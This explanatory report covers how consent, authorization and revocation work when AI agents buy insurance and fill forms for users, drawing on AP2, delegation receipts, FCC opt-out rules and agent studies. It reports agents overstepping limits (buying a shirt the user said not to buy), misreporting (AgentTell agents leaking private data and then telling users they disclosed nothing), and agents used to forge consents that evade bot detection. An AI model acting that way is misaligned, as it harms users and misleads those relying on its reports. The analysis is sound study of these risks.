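The shared hash ties the payment to the purchase. A thief who copied the payment mandate couldn't use it for a different order, and if an insurer later demanded $1,390, its signature on the $1,310 offer would be evidence against it. The design also limits what each company learns. The wallet sees the amount and the seller but doesn't need the policy details. In a dispute, someone can use the hash to match the payment and purchase records.

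When the user will be absent, they approve a range of possible orders in advance. The user signs "open" mandates that list conditions such as permitted sellers, acceptable items, a maximum amount and an expiry time. These mandates also contain the agent's public key, so no other software can use them. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs the final "closed" mandates with its own key and presents both sets. The seller checks the order against the conditions on sellers and items, while the wallet and the payment processor check the payment. A seller that can't tell whether an order meets the conditions can require the user to come back and approve it.

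An agent may not reuse an open mandate until it has a signed rejection of the first order, so one that pays Insurer A and never sees a confirmation page can't simply try Insurer C. The rule depends partly on the agent's own software, since wallets are allowed to refuse overlapping orders but don't have to.

AP2 works better for buying shoes than for buying insurance. Its standard condition for items lists product codes, and a personal insurance quote has no code until the insurer produces it. A maximum deductible would need a new type of condition, and any seller that didn't recognize it would have to treat it as unmet. More importantly, the protocol covers only the purchase. The agent would have dealt with the "marketing partners" box earlier, on the quote form, so the mandates might not record it.

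The user's signature may also be made with a key that isn't the user's. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows two arrangements. In one, the user holds a digital credential from an issuer such as a bank, and the approval screen signs with that credential. In the other, the company that provides the agent runs the screen and signs with its own key after the user approves. The second arrangement is simpler and may satisfy an insurer that trusts the company. But if the user says the company's screen never appeared, the signature only records the company's claim that it did.

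### Who pays for the shirt?

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, illustrated the limits of such evidence with an example in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money. Can anyone prove you authorised it* (August 2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has a record of the order from the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

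Luitel says AP2 supplies part of that connection, because its records can show the limits the user approved and what each company saw. But AP2 doesn't determine who bears the loss, how long each company must keep the evidence or how anyone can retrieve it later. The specification places these questions outside its scope.

The criticism about losses is correct, but a technical standard may be the wrong place to settle them because liability depends on the law of agency, payment rules and the companies' contracts. Card networks already have procedures for disputed charges and could add a rule for agents that exceed a signed limit. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance group now developing agent payment specifications. The lack of storage rules is harder to defend, since even a perfect signature is useless to a user if the shop has deleted the document.

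Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a verifiable link between different companies' records. He suggests giving each task a random reference number that every company stores with its own record, under limits the agent's provider has signed.

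### A receipt before the agent starts

Under AP2, sellers and payment companies are meant to check what an agent may do. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, a draft by Nelson (2026), addresses the separate risk that the company running the agent may misstate or quietly change what the user allowed.

The company first shows the user its instructions to the agent, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the period they cover. The user signs these with a private key, which produces a "delegation receipt". The receipt then goes to an append-only log, where each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so any attempt to change or remove an old entry can be detected. An independent service supplies the time. The agent may not start until the log has confirmed the receipt.

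Before every action, the agent's software must check that the user hasn't revoked the receipt, that the signature is valid and that the action falls within the permitted scope and period. It also compares a hash of the company's current instructions with the one in the receipt. If the company has since told the agent to accept marketing offers, the hashes will differ and the action must not go ahead.

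The company under suspicion may also run the software that performs these checks, so it could skip a check, or calculate the hash from the old instructions while giving the agent new ones. Nelson offers an optional defence in which protected hardware measures the model and its settings. Without something like it, the log proves only what the user signed, and the agent may later have received something different.

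The protocol also assumes that only the user can use the private key. Nelson recommends keeping the key in a secure chip when the signer must not be able to deny the signature, but the draft doesn't require this. If the company's app creates the key and stores it on the company's servers, the company could sign a receipt that the user has never seen. Keeping the key in a secure chip on the user's phone avoids that problem, but the user then needs a way to replace the key if the phone is lost.

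Version 10 of the draft dates from June 13, 2026, and is due to expire on December 15. Nelson submitted it independently, and its intended status is "informational", so it would not become an internet standard even if it passed the IETF's publishing process. His company, Authproof, offers a hosted service based on the protocol and therefore has an interest in its adoption.

### A record for the insurance errand

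Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that a dispute over an agent's payment raises three questions: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those limits. The insurance errand also involves a sister's data and several agreements that include no payment, so its record has to cover more.

| What the record holds | Who supplies it | Which dispute it settles |
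|---|---|---|
| The user's original request, beside the written grant | The agent's provider | Whether the software misread "under $1,400 a year" |
| The approval screen as the user saw it, with the time and the key that signed | Whoever runs the screen | Whether the user approved the grant |
| The agent's model version and its provider's instructions | The agent's provider | Whether the provider changed the agent after the approval |
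| The message to the sister and her reply | The sister and the agent's provider | Whether she agreed that insurers could have her driving record |
| Each form as the agent left it, with the wording and state of every checkbox | The agent's provider and the insurer | Whether a "marketing partner" may call |
| The signed offer of $1,310 for twelve months with a $2,500 deductible | Insurer A | Whether the user got the policy on offer |
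| The question about the deductible and the answer | The user and the agent's provider | Whether the agent had permission to exceed the $1,000 limit |
| Signed receipts and rejections | The insurers and the payment processor | Whether the agent bought one policy or two |
| Any withdrawal of permission, with the time | The user | Whether a later action still had permission |

The form entries matter most for unwanted calls, but neither AP2 nor a lead certificate fully covers them. A certificate shows that someone ticked a box, but not whether the user wanted it ticked. A provider's log could show that the agent left Insurer B's site without ticking anything. If a partner of Insurer B called anyway, the partner would have to produce its own record of a session, which a judge could compare with the provider's log.

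Much of this record would be excessive for a smaller task. If an agent only compares prices on public pages, a list of the sites it visited is enough.

### What a signature leaves open

Engineers call a signature "non-repudiable" when the holder of the key can't plausibly deny having made it. Such a signature links a key to a document. To show that the user agreed, someone also has to establish that the user controlled the key, that the screen accurately described the document, and that the user understood the description.

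Technical design can do a lot to show who approved an action and what they saw. A secure chip ties the signing key to a phone, and a fingerprint ties the phone to a person. A saved image of the approval screen lets a judge compare its wording with the rule the software enforced. Nelson's draft bans natural language from the fields that list permitted actions, because software has to apply them exactly. Few users could read those fields, so they are really agreeing to whatever summary the company shows them. This makes the summary more important to keep than the signed code.

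It is harder to record whether the user understood what they agreed to. tianpan.co's *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026) gives the example of an agent that buys a $380 flight to Denver International when the user meant a regional airport. The purchase is within every limit in the mandates the user signed, so those mandates would be evidence against the user if they complained.

The best evidence of understanding is often something the user wrote. If the agent asks about the deductible and the user replies, "$2,500 is fine, the car isn't worth much", the reply shows that the user knew what a deductible was and had a reason for accepting it. A fingerprint approving a paragraph that the agent wrote is much weaker evidence. Providers should keep the user's own words next to the structured rule, even though a payment processor can use only the rule.

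### The costs of keeping proof

A record detailed enough to settle disputes also contains a lot of personal information. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2022), a man had answered questions about his medical history to get a life insurance quote. He alleged that TrustedForm, a tool for proving consent, recorded the session before he had agreed to anything. The Ninth Circuit let his case continue, holding that California's wiretapping law requires consent before the recording starts.

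Agents' logs could reveal more. Under Nelson's draft, the entry for each action includes its type and destination, so it might show that the agent contacted a divorce lawyer even if the message stayed secret. The software must also log every action it blocks, with the full context, so if the rules stopped an agent from opening a letter from a clinic, the log would still show the attempt. Hashes hide the contents of a receipt, but if someone always signs with the same key, their receipts still show when they delegated something. An append-only log makes that history hard to erase.

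Whoever keeps the log can influence what it proves. A chain of hashes exposes later changes, but it doesn't reveal an entry that was false when written or an event that nobody logged. The keeper also chooses what to hand over in a dispute. A provider accused of letting its agent overspend might quickly produce the user's broad instruction but delay producing the narrower one that followed. Signatures from both sides reduce this risk, because a provider can't easily suppress an order that the shop has signed and stored. Giving the user a complete copy would reduce it further.

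Users may also have to answer for records they have never seen, such as an agent's log of the terms it accepted for them. Luitel proposes sending the user a plain-language receipt, such as a note that the agent searched three stores and that the system blocked a purchase. Such receipts let users catch mistakes early, but they also create a legal risk, because a user who ignores a receipt for an unauthorized purchase may look like Royal Seas, which had the mismatched names and kept accepting the calls. That comparison would be harsh on someone who receives forty automatic receipts a week, and courts should expect less investigation from a consumer than from a cruise company.

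## How does a user withdraw permission, and what must then stop?

The record for the insurance errand shows when the user withdrew permission, but the time alone doesn't establish what had to stop. A user who tells an agent to stop may mean the form on the screen, the whole errand or all access to their accounts, and other companies may already be acting on the same permission. US telephone regulators have spent more than ten years on the simpler problem of how much consent a person withdraws by replying "stop" to a text.

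### From any reasonable method to one

In 2015 the FCC ruled that people who had agreed to receive robocalls, which the agency takes to include automated texts, could withdraw consent in any reasonable way that made their wish clear. A company could not insist on its own procedure. Telling an employee at a bill-payment counter could be enough.

The FCC wrote this principle into its regulations in 2024. Under the rules in the Federal Register (2024), callers had to act on a withdrawal within a reasonable time, at most ten business days, and could send one text to confirm it. Three methods always counted as reasonable: using an automated option during the call, replying to a text with a standard word such as "stop", and using a website or phone number that the caller provided. The National Law Review noted that callers could not make any one method the only way to withdraw.

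The 2024 rules also contained a "revoke all" provision, under which a customer who replied "stop" to a payment reminder would also withdraw consent to appointment reminders and power-cut warnings from the same company. In April 2025 the FCC postponed the provision for a year at the request of banks and others. These companies had trouble designing a system that could determine which messages a customer meant to stop, according to Manatt's *FCC Delays “Revoke All” Provision of New Revocation Rules*. In January 2026 the FCC postponed the provision again, to January 31, 2027, while it considered changing the requirement.

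The FCC replaced the provision in an order released on October 1, 2026, which took effect on November 25. Under the new wording, callers "may interpret" an opt-out from an informational call as covering only that category of call (quoted by the law firm Wiley in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, 2026). The order also lets callers limit consumers to one or more of the three listed methods for withdrawing consent, if the call or text clearly discloses this. Other callers must still accept any reasonable method.

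An opt-out from a marketing call, however, still ends all automated marketing from that caller. If a user buys Insurer A's policy and agrees to its automated messages, the effect of "stop" can therefore depend on whether the user is responding to marketing or to another kind of message.

| The user replies "stop" to | Insurer A must end | Insurer A may continue |
|---|---|---|
| A payment reminder | Payment reminders | Renewal notices, claims updates and marketing |
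| An offer of home insurance | All its automated marketing | Payment reminders, renewal notices and claims updates |

The FCC gave its reasons in a September draft of the order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026). It argued that someone who is tired of payment reminders has not made a decision about power-cut warnings, and may not realize that one reply would end both. In a survey cited by the American Bankers Association, 62 percent of respondents worried that the old provision would make their bank stop all messages, including fraud alerts. That worry was somewhat exaggerated, because some fraud alerts are exempt from the consent requirement. When the FCC first postponed the provision, it noted that it had confirmed in 2024 that a withdrawal would not affect exempt calls unless the person opted out in response to one of them.

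Consumer groups largely agreed with the banks, and according to the draft nobody who commented opposed the change. But the National Consumer Law Center attached two conditions. The caller would have to disclose clearly in the message that "stop" ended only that type of message, and offer an automated way to end every type that required consent. The new wording that Wiley quotes contains neither condition. The FCC is still taking comments on whether to require a single "revoke all" option, which one industry group opposed as a burden. Without these conditions, a person can reply "stop", believe that all the messages will end, and get another the next day from a different category, as defined by the caller.

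The Center got more of what it wanted on exclusive methods of withdrawing consent. It had supported them if they were easy, automated and clearly disclosed, and if callers had to choose from the three on the list. Businesses had complained that employees had to read and interpret free-form requests. One commenter claimed that some people deliberately used ambiguous phrases instead of following the simple instructions so that they could sue. The drawback is that a company may now be entitled to ignore a customer who tells an employee in plain words to stop the texts.

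Courts don't have to follow the FCC here either. In *Gager v. Dell* (2013), decided before any of these rules, a federal appeals court held that a woman could withdraw her consent by letter because consent is revocable under common law. But in *Reyes v. Lincoln* (2017), another appeals court held that a man who had agreed to calls as a term of his car lease could not withdraw that consent without the other party's agreement. If an agent accepts such a term, its user could therefore be unable to withdraw consent alone, at least in the states where *Reyes* applies.

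The FCC is also considering a shorter deadline. The American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and ACA International, which represents debt collectors, jointly proposed seven business days instead of ten. They also want people to be able to opt out of any automated text by replying to it, which some senders' systems don't allow.

### What "stop" means to an agent

Withdrawal of consent can be narrow or broad, just as consent can. Under the new telephone rules, a caller may assume the narrow meaning, because the broad one could block a message the customer wanted. For AI agents, it is usually better to assume the broad meaning at first.

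An agent should treat an unclear "stop" as applying to the whole errand until the user says what they meant. Suppose the user types "stop" while the agent is filling in Insurer B's form. If the agent abandons only that form and goes on to buy Insurer A's policy, the user may be left with a contract they didn't want. Pausing everything to ask would delay the errand by only a few minutes if the user meant just the form.

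Pausing can cause harm, though. If the agent has cancelled the old car insurance but not yet bought the new policy, stopping leaves the user uninsured. The agent should still stop, but it must tell the user at once what remains unfinished. An agent can reduce this risk by choosing a safer order, such as buying the new policy before cancelling the old one.

Ending a task is also different from disconnecting an account. A user who cancels the search for insurance may want the agent to keep reading their email for other tasks. A user who disconnects the email account may expect the agent to delete the messages it has already copied. Zhou and Zhang point out that a stored result can remain after the agent loses access to its source. Users can't make these choices with a single "stop" button, so providers need separate controls for pausing a task, removing access and deleting data.

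### How 60 minutes becomes 180

An access token normally has an expiry time. If the user withdraws permission and nobody tells the service, the agent can keep using the token until it expires. A short lifetime limits the possible damage but forces the agent to renew the token often.

Alternatively, the service can check with the token's issuer every time the agent makes a request. Withdrawal then takes effect almost immediately. But the agent can't work when the issuer is offline, and the issuer learns when and where the agent is active. Services can compromise by storing (caching) the issuer's answer and relying on it for a while.

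When services rely on each other to check whether permission still stands, their caching delays can add up. Suppose a quote broker checks with the company that runs the user's agent, a form-filling service checks with the broker, and a payment service checks with the form-filling service. Each reuses the answer it gets for up to 60 minutes. If the user withdraws permission at noon, the payment service could still treat it as valid until almost 3 p.m.

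1. The broker last checked just before noon, so it trusts the permission until almost 1 p.m.
2. Just before 1 p.m., the form-filling service checks with the broker, which still has the old answer. It now trusts the permission until almost 2 p.m.
3. Just before 2 p.m., the payment service checks with the form-filling service and gets the same old answer. It can accept payments until almost 3 p.m.

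The longest delay is the number of services multiplied by the cache time, or 3 × 60 = 180 minutes. If all three services checked directly with the agent's provider, the longest delay would be 60 minutes. They could get the same result by passing on the original expiry time with each answer, so that no service starts a new hour from an old check.

### Withdrawing one link in a chain

A user may also want to withdraw one permission and keep the others. Suppose a shopping agent and a budgeting agent have each authorized the same document agent to read the user's insurance folder. The user ends only the shopping agent's arrangement with the document agent.

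*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two ways a system can get revocation wrong. In over-revocation, it disables the document agent and every agent below it in the chain, even though the budgeting agent's authorization is still valid. In under-revocation, it leaves an agent with access it should have lost. This can happen when the document agent has passed work to a translation agent at another company and the system checks only the first company's records.

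Their scheme, VERA, treats the delegations as a network, G. If e is the delegation that the user withdraws, the agents that should lose permission are:

T(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

Here reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the user, the original source of authority, by at least one unbroken path of delegations. An agent therefore loses permission only if every path to it went through e. The document agent keeps its access because the path through the budgeting agent is intact.

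When a user withdraws several delegations at once, the system must consider them together. Suppose two agents have each delegated permission to a document agent, and the user ends both delegations. A system that checks each withdrawal separately finds that the other delegation is still valid, so it leaves the document agent enabled. Liu, Yu and Jiang tested batches of withdrawals in simulated networks, and in about 21 percent of them, checking separately missed at least one agent that should have been disabled.

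The researchers also ran 500 trials of workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for AI agents. In 320 selected withdrawals, the affected agent had another valid delegation. VERA preserved the agent's access every time, while a system that disabled everything below the withdrawn link removed it every time. A system confined to one company's records failed in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached an agent at another company. They designed the workflows themselves, so these results don't show how often such failures happen in consumer products.

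Under VERA, any one valid delegation is enough to give an agent access. That rule is wrong for the sister's driving record, because sharing it requires her permission as well as the user's. If she withdraws hers, the sharing should stop even if the user's permission still stands. Liu, Yu and Jiang acknowledge that such cases need a different rule. Even where one delegation is enough, a user who thinks they have removed the document agent's access may be surprised that it still has it. A settings page should list the agents that still have access and who authorized them.

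The scheme also determines who loses permission, not how soon they find out. In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang note that revocation methods of this kind depend on coordination between services. Liu, Yu and Jiang leave that problem to others but suggest budgeting for the delay:

actions after withdrawal = actions per minute × (cache time + delivery time)

For example, if an agent takes two actions a minute, notice of the withdrawal takes five minutes to arrive, and the cached permission lasts another 60 minutes, the agent could take 130 actions after its user has withdrawn permission.

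### Jobs already in the queue

Suppose the agent has scheduled a payment service to buy Insurer A's policy at 6 p.m., and the user withdraws permission at 5 p.m. The agent's provider receives confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the token and shuts the agent down. At 6 p.m. the payment service buys the policy anyway, because the job was already in its queue and no longer needed the token.

MCP and A2A are two standards that connect agents with tools and with each other. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) point out that cancelling a task under either standard is a request to the remote service. A confirmation of the cancellation doesn't prove that all the work has stopped.

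In one solution, the system first ends the permission at its source, so that nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then installs a barrier, at the last point before an action takes effect, that rejects queued jobs depending on the old permission. The services must also account for actions that went through before the barrier was in place and messages still travelling between them.

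Zhu and Wang allow three results: the withdrawal is complete, something is still active, or the outcome is uncertain. If a service doesn't answer, the result stays uncertain, however long the system waits. Consumer products should make the same distinction. "Access removed" is misleading if the provider has revoked a token but doesn't know what is still in a payment service's queue.

In the tests, a late action went through in all three runs that only cancelled the task or ended the permission at its source. The late action failed in both runs that combined ending the permission with a barrier. The tests didn't involve real outside providers, and the method works only if every relevant service takes part. If a shop neither installs a barrier nor reports its pending orders, the result is uncertain.

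### Orders, disclosures and acceptances

No barrier can reverse an action that has already taken effect. Withdrawing the agent's permission doesn't cancel a policy it has bought, erase a driving record from an insurer's files or tell a company that the agent agreed to its calls. Someone must have a further duty to deal with these effects.

| What the agent has already done | What withdrawal changes | What a further duty could add |
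|---|---|---|
| Bought Insurer A's policy | The agent can't buy another | **Cancel:** the agent's provider uses any right to cancel, after telling the user the cost |
| Sent the sister's driving record to three insurers | The agent can't send it to a fourth | **Delete:** insurers that made no sale erase what they don't have to keep |
| Accepted calls from "marketing partners" | The agent can't accept more | **Notify:** the provider tells the site, and the site tells every company that received the number |

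A duty to notify others of a withdrawal would often matter most, because the law may protect people who haven't heard about it. Under the law of agency, a representative who has lost actual authority can keep apparent authority for as long as the other side reasonably believes the actual authority continues. Under Regulation E, notice has to reach the bank, so telling only the agent's provider isn't enough. The provider knows which companies the agent dealt with, so it is better placed than the user to send these notices quickly.

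EU law already contains such a duty for personal data. A person who withdraws consent can have the data erased if the company has no other legal ground for keeping it. The company must then tell everyone it shared the data with about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Withdrawal doesn't make the earlier use unlawful.

The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to a chain of companies in *Proximus* (2022). A man asked the phone company Proximus to leave his details out of its directories. Proximus removed them, then published them again after his own phone company sent an update. The court held that when several companies rely on one consent, a person can withdraw it by contacting any one of them. That company must then inform the company that supplied the data and any companies it passed the data to. Under this principle, someone who had authorized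 290 marketing partners with a single tick would need to contact only one of them to withdraw consent from all. US callers have no equivalent duty to pass an opt-out to the other companies that bought the same lead.

A duty to cancel needs limits, because cancelling can be expensive. The agent's provider could stop an unpaid order automatically, but it should ask the user before cancelling a car insurance policy they are already driving under. The provider also can't create a right to cancel where the law and the contract give none. EU consumers can withdraw from many online purchases within 14 days, but US law has no such general rule.

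Deletion can conflict with other duties. A company that erases a phone number completely may buy it again from a lead seller and call it, so it has to keep the number on a list of people not to contact. It also has to use that list, and Fluent's publishers often did not. The law may require an insurer to keep an application, and the user may need the agent's log to dispute a purchase. A workable duty would require companies to separate these records from data in active use and set a date for erasing them.

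### Agents that opt out for their users

People often put up with unwanted subscriptions and calls because ending them takes effort. An AI agent could do much of this work by keeping a list of the consents it has given, identifying which companies call, and sending each of them an opt-out.

Under the FCC's exclusive methods, an agent can reliably send the exact word a caller's system expects, which largely removes the complaint about ambiguous requests. But the agent needs access to the right channel to withdraw consent.

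| The caller's only method | What the agent needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An automated option during the call | The ability to answer the user's phone | The agent misses the call, or can't operate the menu |
| A reply such as "stop" | The ability to text from the user's number | The reply ends one category when the user wanted to end them all |
| A website or phone number | The link or number, and any details the company requires | The site blocks software, or a fraudulent text leads to a fake opt-out page |

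Under the old rule, an agent without access to the user's phone could have withdrawn consent by sending the company a clear email. Now a caller that accepts only replies to its texts may ignore that email. Giving an agent control of a person's phone just to opt out of calls is a lot of access for a small task. The FCC could reduce the problem by requiring callers that choose an exclusive method to also accept a standard electronic opt-out.

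Agents can also opt users out of too many messages. A user who says "get rid of these texts" after receiving three advertisements probably doesn't want to lose messages from a pharmacy. The agent should treat a general instruction like this as permission to opt out of marketing, but ask before it ends medical, banking or safety messages.

California has more developed rules for opting out through someone else. Its privacy regulations let consumers use an authorized agent, which can be a person or a business. AI software is neither, but the company that runs it could qualify. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, already offers an app, Permission Slip, that sends privacy requests for its users.

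The proof that California requires depends on the request. To opt a consumer out of the sale of personal data, the agent needs the consumer's signed written permission, and the business has up to 15 business days to comply. For a request to delete data, the business may also require the consumer to verify their identity or confirm the agent's permission directly. This difference is sensible because a mistaken opt-out does little harm and is easy to reverse, while an impostor could use a deletion request to destroy records that someone needs. But if the confirmation goes to an inbox that the AI agent controls, the agent could approve its own request, so the business would need a channel that only the consumer can use.

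Consumers can also refuse automatically through a browser signal called Global Privacy Control, which businesses covered by California's privacy law must treat as an opt-out from the sale or sharing of data. From January 1, 2027, California will require browsers to include a setting that sends such a signal. An AI agent that uses its own browser should send the signal too, or its user may lose a protection they have when browsing themselves.

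In California, consumers can use a single deletion request to reach all of the more than 500 registered data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The state's Delete Act of 2023 created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) for these requests, and it opened to consumers in January 2026. The Act requires the platform to let authorized agents help.

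Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and process them within another 45, so a request can take up to 90 days. If a broker acquires information about the same person again, it must delete that too. A broker that fails to delete data on time faces a fine of $200 per request per day, far more than the 8 cents for which Viceroy sold a lead.

DROP doesn't generally cover information that a company collected directly from the consumer. If the agent had typed the user's number into Insurer B's form before abandoning the site, a DROP request could cover the copy held by a broker that later bought the number, but not Insurer B's own copy. The agent would have to send Insurer B a separate request, and it would need a record of what it entered to do so.

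## Could AI agents become consent farms?

Consent farms depended on millions of people clicking without reading. An agent that can fill in an opt-out form can fill in a sweepstakes entry just as quickly. If agents do the clicking, companies might collect meaningless consents even more easily, or their forms might no longer work.

Unlike a consent farm, an AI agent's provider has a reason to refuse bad consents. Fluent's visitors never asked it to act for them, and it made its money by selling their details. Users choose an agent to work for them, and some pay $20 a month or more for it. They can also switch to a rival if the agent brings them sales calls, although they would first have to trace the calls back to it. How strong the provider's reason is depends on who else pays it.

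### What an agent changes

The telemarketing cases involved deceptive pages, consent bundled across several partners, resold leads, fabricated leads, ignored refusals and payment by volume. An AI agent makes some of these faults less likely and others worse.

Small grey text like Fluent's does little to fool an agent that reads the page's code, where it is as legible as the words on a green button. A pre-ticked box is harder to handle, because the agent has to notice it and untick it, even though the task doesn't require that.

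An agent could also review all 290 names on a partner list in seconds. But if the site offers one box for the whole list, the agent still has to accept everyone or no one.

Once an agent has ticked the consent box, the site can sell the user's number like any other. The lead may be worth more than usual, because people sometimes mistype or invent a number to get past a form, while an agent can copy the real one from the user's account.

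An agent could fabricate consent by accident. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) gave eight commercial agents the details of a fictitious woman, Sarah, and sent them to shoe pages that asked for personal information. Agents that kept Sarah's details private mostly entered placeholders, such as "test@example.com", or reported that they couldn't get the price. A false email address probably does no harm. But if an agent invents a phone number to complete a quote form, the number may belong to a stranger, who would then get calls based on a consent record that looks normal.

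Agents can also ignore refusals without anyone profiting from it. *AgentTell* (2026) describes a test in which agents read private information on one website and then carried out a task on another. The user had told them not to disclose the information, and the task didn't require them to. In 61.1 percent of sessions, the agents' choices on the second site revealed it. In about a third of those sessions, the agent assured the user that it had disclosed nothing. Unlike Fluent's publishers, these agents had no financial reason to overlook a refusal, so good incentives alone won't make an agent respect one.

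Agents may also disregard other people's refusals. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask programs to stay away. Kadaboina cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agents, in which only six had a clear statement that their crawlers respect this file.

### Three routes to hollow consent

A provider could collect one broad grant when people sign up, under terms that include the sentence "You authorize the agent to accept the terms of our partners." A user who skips the terms, as most people do, would then have agreed to whatever the partners' terms contain, including marketing calls. The provider could send every partner a record with the user's name, the date and a signed copy of the grant, which would be better documentation than Viceroy sold. The practice would still be consent laundering, carried out inside a single company.

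US telephone law offers some protection against this hypothetical scheme. The FTC's rule requires consent to robocalls to name a specific seller, and the sentence names none. It also doesn't clearly state that the user wants calls from a particular insurer. The scheme would work better for ordinary terms of use, including clauses that send disputes to private arbitration, because courts enforce those terms more readily.

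An honest agent could also produce hollow consents by trying to finish its task. If Insurer B's site won't show a price until someone ticks the "marketing partners" box, the agent may tick it. The number of these consents is probably modest for now. A few weeks after its launch, Muse had about 3 million weekly users. If one in ten of them sent it to a page with such a box each week, and it ticked every one, it would produce about 43,000 consents a day, compared with the more than 900,000 registrations a day that Fluent claimed.

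A dishonest operator could use agents to submit forms for people who never asked them to. Lead generators did something similar without AI. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that millions of public comments sent to the FCC in 2017 about internet regulation had used people's names without their consent. Three lead generators, including Fluent, paid more than $4.4 million in total to settle over their part. A college student, working alone with automated software, had submitted another 7.7 million fake comments.

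Agents would make such fakes harder to detect. Lead certificates rely on checks for unnatural scrolling and mouse movement, but Pattison and colleagues point out that agents can avoid the patterns that gave away earlier bots. A fabricated session could therefore come with a genuine certificate. The most likely culprits are marketers who earn money for each registration they bring to someone else's site. They could give an agent a list of stolen names and have it fill in the forms. They wouldn't need a consumer product like Muse, because they could run freely available software on their own computers.

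### Do agents tick the box?

Cookie banners provide the most direct evidence on whether honest agents accept optional terms. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three models on each type of banner, ten times per model. When the banner sat at the foot of the page and could be ignored, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash always accepted it, while GPT-4o never did. When the banner blocked the page, the models accepted it in 28 of 30 trials. None opened the detailed settings, where they could have refused. But all three declined a banner with openly manipulative wording, such as a claim that "97.3% of users choose full activation".

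Ukani and colleagues asked eight agents to find the cheapest shoes on a site whose cookie banner was as easy to refuse as to accept, with a button for each. They varied how much the banner obstructed the page. Four of the agents accepted all cookies in at least one version. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use did so only when they had to respond to the banner before they could see the shoes. One configuration of Browser Use, an open-source agent, accepted every banner because a developer had included, by default, a browser extension that dismisses banners by accepting them, so the model never made the choice.

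The same researchers' test with Sarah's details is more like an insurance quote form. Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's agent Director entered Sarah's real email address and ZIP code even when the page already showed the price and offered only a discount in return. They also disclosed her race and sexual orientation when a page included questions about them. Claude for Chrome gave her age and ZIP code only when the price depended on them.

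Other experiments cover deceptive design more broadly. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (Ersoy, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used four purpose-built websites with traps such as a warranty quietly added to the shopping cart. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added deceptive elements to real shopping sites, and *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) used both generated pages and copies of real ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) included unrequested donations. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) examined marketplaces that favour certain products without making false claims.

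| Experiment | Models | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ersoy and colleagues | GPT-4o in six agents (main test) | 88 scenarios with one trap each | Agents fell for the trap 41% of the time |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 313 tasks on 55 real sites | Agents fell for 32–38% of traps, people for 33% |
| Cuvin and colleagues | GPT-5, GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 600 generated tasks and 100 from real sites | On generated tasks, agents fell for 60–79%, people for 31% |
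| Shi and colleagues | GPT-5.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus | 630 cases per agent | GPT-5.1 resisted pop-ups but kept missing inflated totals |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and four other model families | 52 purchases, each with and without steering | Agents' choice of the best product fell from 79% to 17% |

Guo and colleagues found that people avoided options the site had already selected 44 percent of the time, while agents avoided them only 13 to 37 percent of the time. Of the study's results, these bear most on consent. The study had 29 participants, so the difference between people and any one agent could be due to chance. The participants were also young, with a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least weekly, so the average person might avoid these options less often.

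Guo's and Cuvin's teams report similar results for people but different results for agents. This may be partly because Cuvin's team tested its generated pages on an agent and used the results to make the traps harder to avoid. That can't fully explain the difference, because agents also fell for 55 to 71 percent of the traps taken from real sites.

Low rates can also be misleading. In the test by Ersoy and colleagues, Agent-E fell for only 12 percent of the traps, mostly because it got stuck before reaching them. Skyvern and Browser Use, the two agents that finished the most tasks when a trap was present, fell for about 70 percent. They were good at getting past obstacles, and accepting an offer is often the quickest way past a pop-up.

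Cuvin and colleagues concluded that larger models and more reasoning made agents easier to manipulate, but newer evidence suggests the opposite. In a general store with all the steering switched on, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol bought it 52 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 90 percent at high effort. But when they enlarged the catalogue to more than 2,000 products, steering cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 90 percent to zero, and the model viewed only the first of 88 pages.

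These scores record which product an agent bought but not which boxes it ticked. The cookie tests date from 2025, and none of the experiments measures how often a model released in 2026 accepts optional marketing terms. Newer agents may well do better, but products differed widely in 2025, which is a reason to test each one.

### Who pays the provider?

Fluent earned about 15 cents for each lead, whether or not the person ever bought anything. Most agent providers began with subscriptions, which give them no reason to collect consents, but some are adding other sources of income. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a small fee on each sale and the fee would not influence which products ChatGPT showed. In January 2026 it announced tests of ads on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans and promised to keep the ads separate from the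 answers. Both statements predate Dots and ChatGPT Wallet. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. In October 2025, before it launched Muse, it said it would use people's conversations with its AI features to personalize ads.

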